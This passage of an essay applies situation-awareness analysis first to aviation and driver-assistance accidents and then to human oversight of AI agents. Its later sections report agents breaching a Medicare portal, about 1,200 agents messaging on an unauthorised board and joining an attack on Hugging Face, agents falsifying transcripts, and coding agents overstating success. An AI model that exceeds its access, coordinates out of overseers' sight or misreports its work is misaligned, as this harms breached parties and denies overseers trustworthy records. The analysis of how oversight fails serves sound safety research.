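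| Exchanges | Keep Volvo's emergency braking on during tests (Tempe) | Uber | Yes |
| Organisations and rules | Put a second person back in each test car (Tempe) | Uber | Yes |
| Organisations and rules | Restrict driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for (Williston) | NTSB | Partly: Tesla tightened attention checks off the highway but still allowed Autopilot there |

### Fixes that needed no reanalysis

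Only the sidestick proposal in the table came from an analysis of distributed situation awareness (DSA). The official report on Kegworth made 31 recommendations, the last of them in 1990, 16 years before Stanton and colleagues set out the theory. About a dozen concerned what pilots knew or could see. These included an alert for the vibration gauges, joint exercises with cabin crew, a role for airline pilots in assessing new displays, and faster research into cameras that would show a crew the outside of the aircraft. A DSA analyst would probably have proposed similar changes. Eleven other recommendations concerned seats, floors, luggage bins and other ways of protecting people in a crash, which a search for failed transactions would not have identified.

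The investigators also wanted airlines to teach pilots how to use vibration gauges to identify a failing engine. They exempted aircraft whose warning computers already alerted the crew to vibration, so they evidently saw the training as a substitute for such an alert.

Pilot training improved slowly after the Kegworth accident. *British Midland Flight 92, G-OBME*, by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes what followed. An industry report of 1993 found that about three accidents a year worldwide resulted from crews responding wrongly to engine trouble. In December 1994 a Jetstream 3100 crashed near Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, after its captain wrongly assumed that an engine had failed. An industry task force reported in 1998 that simulators gave a misleading picture of engine failures and that pilots had too little training in recognising them. New training material and simulator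 data followed in 2009, 20 years after Kegworth. Only accident counts since then could show whether they helped, but changes to engines and displays over the same period could also have affected those counts.

The reanalysis of Air France 447 lists the lack of an explanation for the autopilot's disconnection among the failures. The BEA had likewise anticipated this point in 2012, when it asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning to tell crews that the computers' monitoring functions had been triggered.

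After the Tempe crash, Uber itself made several changes, which the NTSB described in its report. Besides those in the table, Uber removed the one-second delay before braking and stopped its software from discarding an object's earlier positions when it relabelled the object. Both changes corrected a failed exchange, but the engineers could find the faults from the car's own data.

### Letting one pilot feel what the other is doing

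Salmon and colleagues proposed that pilots tell each other about their control inputs as part of their routine for managing threats and errors, and that the cockpit convey them too, for example through sidestick feedback. They did not specify or test a design.

Boeing's airliners already provide this kind of feedback because the two pilots' control columns move together. Sidesticks can do the same if motors move each stick to match the other. Gulfstream announced a business jet with such sticks, the G500, in October 2014. The reanalysis of flight 447 appeared later, so the G500's sticks cannot have resulted from it.

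Linked sticks might well have helped on flight 447. The pilot not flying apparently thought his colleague was correcting the climb, and a stick still held back in front of him would have shown otherwise. The captain could also have seen it when he returned.

The evidence from other flights is less encouraging. On China Airlines flight 006 and in the fuel-leak incident Norman described, the crews overlooked a turned control wheel in front of them, which an autopilot was moving and nobody was holding. A pilot who is not flying doesn't normally hold the stick either, so he would have to see it move. The pilot not flying on flight 447 was busy reading fault messages.

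A simulator experiment could help settle this. Researchers would assign crews at random to linked or unlinked sticks, have one pilot make a wrong input, and time how long the other took to correct it. Comparing the accident records of Boeing and Airbus would be a poor substitute because their aircraft differ in many other ways.

### What led to Tesla's recall

In August 2021, more than four years after closing its Williston inquiry, NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it widened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot undermined drivers' supervision, according to its *EA22002 Close Resume*.

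NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Investigators excluded 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 81 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, and 131 because the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 14 people died. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

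In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was at least ten, and less than two seconds in only eight. Of the drivers whose actions were recorded, 82 per cent braked only in the last second or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement, so the weakness that the NTSB had pointed out after Williston remained. In July 2023 a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway with cross traffic, much as Joshua Brown's car had done seven years earlier.

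NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in a wide range of conditions. If a Tesla driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed, which gave drivers less reason to avoid steering.

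This comparison does not show that Tesla's design caused more crashes per mile. Most of the other companies relied mainly on customers to report crashes, whereas Tesla's cars could report some automatically, so the difference in counts is partly a difference in reporting. Tesla's data were also incomplete, because the company mostly learned of crashes in which airbags or similar devices had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA therefore relied more on how the crashes had happened than on how many there were.

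### The remedy

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 cars. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and offered a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- an option to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, after which steering by hand cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer
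- stricter attention checks as a car approaches traffic controls off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available
- larger warnings, closer to the driver's line of sight, on the Model 3 and Model Y

The single-pull option is the most interesting of these from a DSA point of view because it lets the driver feel that something has changed without looking at an icon. Previously, a driver who cancelled Autosteer by accident could miss the change because the car kept its speed. With the option on, the car slows noticeably. But on cars already on the road, the owner had to find the option in a menu and turn it on, and NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

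The car applies the suspension automatically. George McGee, the driver in the *Benavides* case, had so many strikeouts that he would probably have lost Autopilot for a week several times under this rule. However, the rule would not affect a driver whose inattention does not trigger the warnings, and many drivers in NHTSA's sample had met the old criteria right up to the crash.

### An inquiry without a known result

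On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons: cars with the update had continued to crash, tests had raised doubts, and part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. Tesla had also made related changes outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

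NHTSA had found 20 crashes of cars with the update, so the update did not prevent every crash. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five an accidental override of the steering. Between August 2022 and August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall average between four and five a month. Without the number of miles driven, these counts don't show whether the update reduced crashes. Cars also received the update at different times, some reports may not have arrived, and the 20 came from a preliminary analysis.

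The laboratory test is more informative because it compared the same cars' behaviour before and after the update. With the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began. That is a poor result for drivers who cover the camera, but it doesn't show how the update works when the camera is uncovered.

The regulator asked Tesla for the missing figures, including weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update, the number of warnings, and how many cars had the single-pull option switched on. With these, it could calculate crashes per mile but not make a controlled comparison, because owners who install an update early may drive differently from those who wait. Tesla could have avoided this problem by sending the update to a random selection of cars first. Delaying a safety fix for the others would have been hard to defend for long, but a few weeks would have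 been enough to show whether the number of warnings changed.

The last known step in the inquiry was in August 2024, when NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla another week to send some of its documents. No later finding on the remedy is known. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as updated, or 98.8 per cent of the recalled cars. A car can count as updated even if its owner has never turned on the single-pull option.

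Serious crashes have continued. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (Straits Times, 2026) reported nearly 50 special federal investigations involving Teslas since 2016. The latest concerned a Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June and killed a 76-year-old woman. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further federal filings. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is a more capable Tesla system that the driver must still supervise. A report that a system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash, and redactions in the federal records make it harder for outsiders to find out whether it did.

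The inquiry into the recall did not cover Full Self-Driving, which raises a similar problem. According to the Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which the cameras did not pick out hazards in fog and other poor conditions, and the software did not quickly alert drivers to take over. Tesla has told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the nine. A better driver monitor would not fix this, because the car has to detect that its cameras' view is poor before it can warn the driver.

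### Does better design work better than telling people to pay attention?

A camera can detect a driver looking away, which a steering-wheel torque sensor cannot, but drivers have found ways to fool it. The Russian-language report *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026) summarises an NBC investigation that found at least 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted with the automation on. Some wore sunglasses to hide their eyes, and others put a doll's head or a photograph of themselves in front of the camera. Videos people choose to post cannot show how common this is. One Californian owner who admitted sleeping at the wheel explained that the automation had improved. If many drivers reason as he did, improvements in the automation will offset some of the benefit of better monitoring.

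Training and rules have a mixed record too. Some of Uber's safety drivers broke the phone ban despite their training, though nobody knows how many more would have broken it without that training.

The best evidence that design changes work comes from equipment that does not need the operator's attention, above all the simulation and track test of Volvo's braking system after the Tempe crash. The braking still helped when it was too late for any warning to help a driver. But both tests covered only one kind of crash.

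None of the changes in the table had a control group, and companies often made several at once. A trial of automatic braking for crossing traffic, the feature missing at Williston, would need to compare otherwise similar cars with and without it. The trial would also need to count every kind of crash, because drivers who trust the car to brake at junctions may watch the road less elsewhere.

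## What the reanalyses imply for people who oversee AI systems

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or searching websites. Companies that use agents usually assign a person to approve their actions, check their results or step in when something goes wrong. The accidents suggest that this person is a safeguard only if the system gives her the information she needs, in time to act and in a form she can use. The pilots of flight 447 could have pushed the nose down at any moment, but that was little help while they did not know the aircraft had stalled.

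Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a similar case about AI agents. They point out that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to check the work, but users have hardly any means of doing so. They also argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, because people who approve one routine request after another stop reading the requests, and people who no longer do a job lose the skill to judge it. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from self-reports or from older kinds of automation.

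### An illustration: an AI agent that edits software

Suppose an online shop sometimes sends customers the same receipt twice, and a supervisor asks an AI agent to fix this. The agent concludes that two identical orders within an hour are one order recorded twice. It changes the code to merge such orders, deletes the supposed duplicates from the database and reports that the job is done. But some of the deleted orders were real, because some customers had ordered the same thing twice.

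An audit of this system begins, like a reanalysis, with who has which information.

| Holder | What it has |
|---|---|
| AI agent | Its one-hour rule, the files it changed, the tests it ran |
| Logs | Every command and result in order, over thousands of lines |
| Supervisor | The knowledge that regular customers often repeat an order |
| Others in the company | The knowledge that an AI agent wrongly deleted records from this database last spring |

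The supervisor knows the fact that makes the AI agent's rule wrong. Any of the four types of transaction failure could prevent either of them from having both the rule and the fact.

| Type | What goes wrong | Design remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The AI agent never mentions the one-hour rule. | List the assumptions that affect the result before the supervisor accepts the change. |
| Inappropriate | It reports that every test passed, although one failed. | Send test results to the supervisor directly from the testing program. |
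| Incomplete | It asks permission to "tidy the database" without saying that this will permanently delete 4,000 records. | State in each request how much will change and whether anyone can undo it. |
| Misunderstood | The supervisor takes a green tick to mean that receipts now work, though no test includes a repeated order. | Show beside the tick which requirements the tests do not cover. |

Sending test results directly is the most dependable of these remedies because it does not rely on the AI agent's account of its own work. The list of assumptions is the least dependable because an AI agent may leave out a rule it considers obvious, and a list of every small choice would be as tiring as collision warnings that are usually false.

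*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that the software show its plan before any consequential work begins, ask for confirmation before an irreversible or unusual step, and let people pause it or take over. These safeguards would probably have caught the deletion, but the supervisor would not have learned about last spring from them, because that information was elsewhere in the company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that oversight is first a problem of organisational design and then one of interfaces.

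### Do supervisors find the mistakes?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation close to this one. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each supervised an AI agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

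Participants corrected 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 hidden defects that had a usable result. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at least four out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, but often they only reran an example they had been given or asked the AI agent to review its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. Participants obtained evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. In five of those, they did not realise what it meant, which is a plain example of a misunderstood transaction. Many more failures happened earlier, because no test or question covered the defect. Showing people which requirements remain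 untested would address that larger group of failures. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this but did not try it.

Detection varied from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the 39 per cent is not a general rate. Detection also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain part of that rise. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so they are only weak evidence that a single success is enough to make a supervisor relax.

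One obvious way to help is to summarise what the AI agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, explored this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Their AI agent answered questions by searching websites, and its standard display listed every step with screenshots. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the AI agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

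The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the AI agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

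For the third study, the researchers linked an improved checklist to the detailed steps and compared it with the standard display. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they correctly spotted an error, they did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The checklist followed the AI agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick, which in effect made an inappropriate transaction more convincing.

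People also let errors through when an AI system only gives advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion presented as coming from AI if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Designers can reduce that effort by making suggestions as easy to reject as to accept.

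Experiments may exaggerate how prone professionals are to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

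Experts also take these shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used AI agents in their work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

### The Medicare files: 83 days before anyone told Australia

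In the experiments, information had to pass only from an AI agent to the person in front of the screen. Two incidents in 2026 involved several organisations. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

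| Period | Days | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | In OpenAI's records of the run, apparently unnoticed |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | With OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | In an inbox, then with staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |

OpenAI found the episode through a retrospective review of billions of runs, so for up to 54 days the company had a record of it but nobody there knew. Similarly, the vibration gauge at Kegworth showed a reading that neither pilot took in. The portal's owner did not know about the episode either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The late notification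 and the missed detection are two separate absent transactions. Faster notification by OpenAI's security team could have saved at most 29 of the 83 days, while better monitoring on either side could have saved most of the rest.

The notification went to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia found it in a daily sweep of the inbox about 35 hours later, treated it as a potential vulnerability and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email. An analyst could call the email a misunderstood transaction, because it said that an OpenAI model had already read files on the server, but the agency at first treated it as a warning about what might happen. Still, it is sensible to check an unexpected claim from outside before alarming ministers. A named contact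 for AI incidents on each side would have removed much of the doubt about who was writing and how urgent it was.

OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the AI agent accessed patient records. The company was investigating itself and relied on its own records.

### July 2026: a message board that nobody was watching

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of their hacking skills. It had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The research organisation METR examined the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical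 Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents had probably been responsible.

The AI agents did well by the standards of distributed situation awareness. They asked each other for information, shared what they had found, divided up the work and warned newcomers about mistakes. The people responsible for the test were not part of this exchange. We can use the theory to describe how well a group informs its own members, but not to judge whether the group should be doing that work. An oversight audit therefore has to start by establishing what information reached the overseer.

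Nobody could have kept up with the board by reading it. At ten seconds an item, one person would need about 194 hours, or 24 working days, to read the 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents produced in about five days. But a monitor could have detected the problem without understanding the messages, because these agents should not have been exchanging anything. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 of them had sent over a thousand. The attack on Hugging Face began more than two days later, on 11 July. An alert on any exchange would also have produced few false alarms, provided that the monitor could distinguish such exchanges from the agents' ordinary use of shared equipment.

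### Where the comparison with accidents weakens

Unlike a pitot tube, which can freeze and give a false airspeed, an AI agent also reports on how well it has done its work, and these reports are sometimes untrue. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write code and found severe cases of overstated success in 1.8 per cent of them. At that rate, a developer who ran 20 sessions a week would meet one about every three weeks. In one case, a faulty tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user. The AI agent recorded specific decisions that the user had never made and saved them in a file for other AI agents to follow.

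A language model made the judgments in that study, using criteria that the researchers checked and refined on samples, so the percentage is approximate. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, instead looked for developers' complaints in 20,574 sessions. They found that the overall failure rate was falling, but inaccurate reports by AI agents made up a growing share of the failures. A larger share of a smaller total may not mean more false reports. The method counts only what developers noticed, so it misses false reports that they believed.

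In the July incident, the logs became unreliable. METR found that AI agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Analysts of flight 447 could trust the flight recorder and check all other evidence against it, but analysts of AI agents may need a record that the agents cannot alter before they can establish who knew what.

Numbers and speed weaken the comparison further. The *Vincennes* had one large team following a few aircraft, whereas METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Overseers also lack standard instruments. Every airline pilot knows what airspeed is and where to find it, but supervisors have no agreed set of readings for judging how close an AI agent is to the limits of its task. The Decoder's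 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators should establish, including which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether the AI agents tried to deceive people. Some of these items could become instruments, but METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which is too slow for someone who has to approve the next step.

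AI agents are easier to study than aircraft in one respect, because researchers can run the same agent on the same task many times and give different supervisors different displays. This lets them test a design change against a control group. The design changes that followed Kegworth and Williston had no control group.

### Can better displays rescue this kind of oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain awareness, and they want employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills. They also cite a less hopeful argument by Passi, one of the three, that the current approach to transparency in AI agents is incompatible with effective oversight. A stronger view is that no display could make oversight effective. A summary written by the AI agent may be false, the full log is too long to read, and a supervisor who has found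 nothing wrong for weeks will look less carefully at either.

The checklist study weakly supports this view for displays that repeat the AI agent's own account. Neither that study nor the hidden-defects study tested a display based on independent measurements, such as a list of requirements that no test covered. The improvement between rounds in the programming experiment also suggests that people can get better at finding defects when they learn what they missed.

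When AI agents are too fast or too numerous for anyone to follow, Volvo's emergency braking is a better precedent than any display, because it did not depend on the driver's attention. The software equivalents are permissions that prevent an AI agent from deleting records, backups from which the company can restore them, and an automatic halt when isolated AI agents start to communicate. The overseer could then work "over the loop", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it, setting objectives and reviewing overall results instead of approving each step. She would give up some control, but she has very little if she approves requests without reading them. Such safeguards can also fail, as they did in June and July, so somebody still has to find out promptly when they do.

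### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law relies mostly on design to make oversight effective. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems with suitable interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used in recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. The system must enable overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider builds in the necessary measures or specifies them for the organisation that uses the system.

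The article places no duty on the individual overseer. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division of duties is close to what the reanalyses recommend, because it puts what the system and the employer give the overseer ahead of what she does with it.

Under this wording, though, a provider might argue that a warning about over-reliance in the manual makes overseers aware of it. The Williston crash is a reason to doubt that such a warning would be enough. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision. If they cannot, the overseer may become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure because her stop button is taken as proof that she was in control.

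None of this is binding yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even after those dates, an AI agent that corrects a shop's receipts would probably fall outside Article 14.

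Regulators could use the time to decide what "effectively" means. One test would be to plant known errors in a system's output, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many its overseers catch under normal working conditions. A provider could then report a detection rate for each kind of error, including those that a stop button comes too late to prevent.
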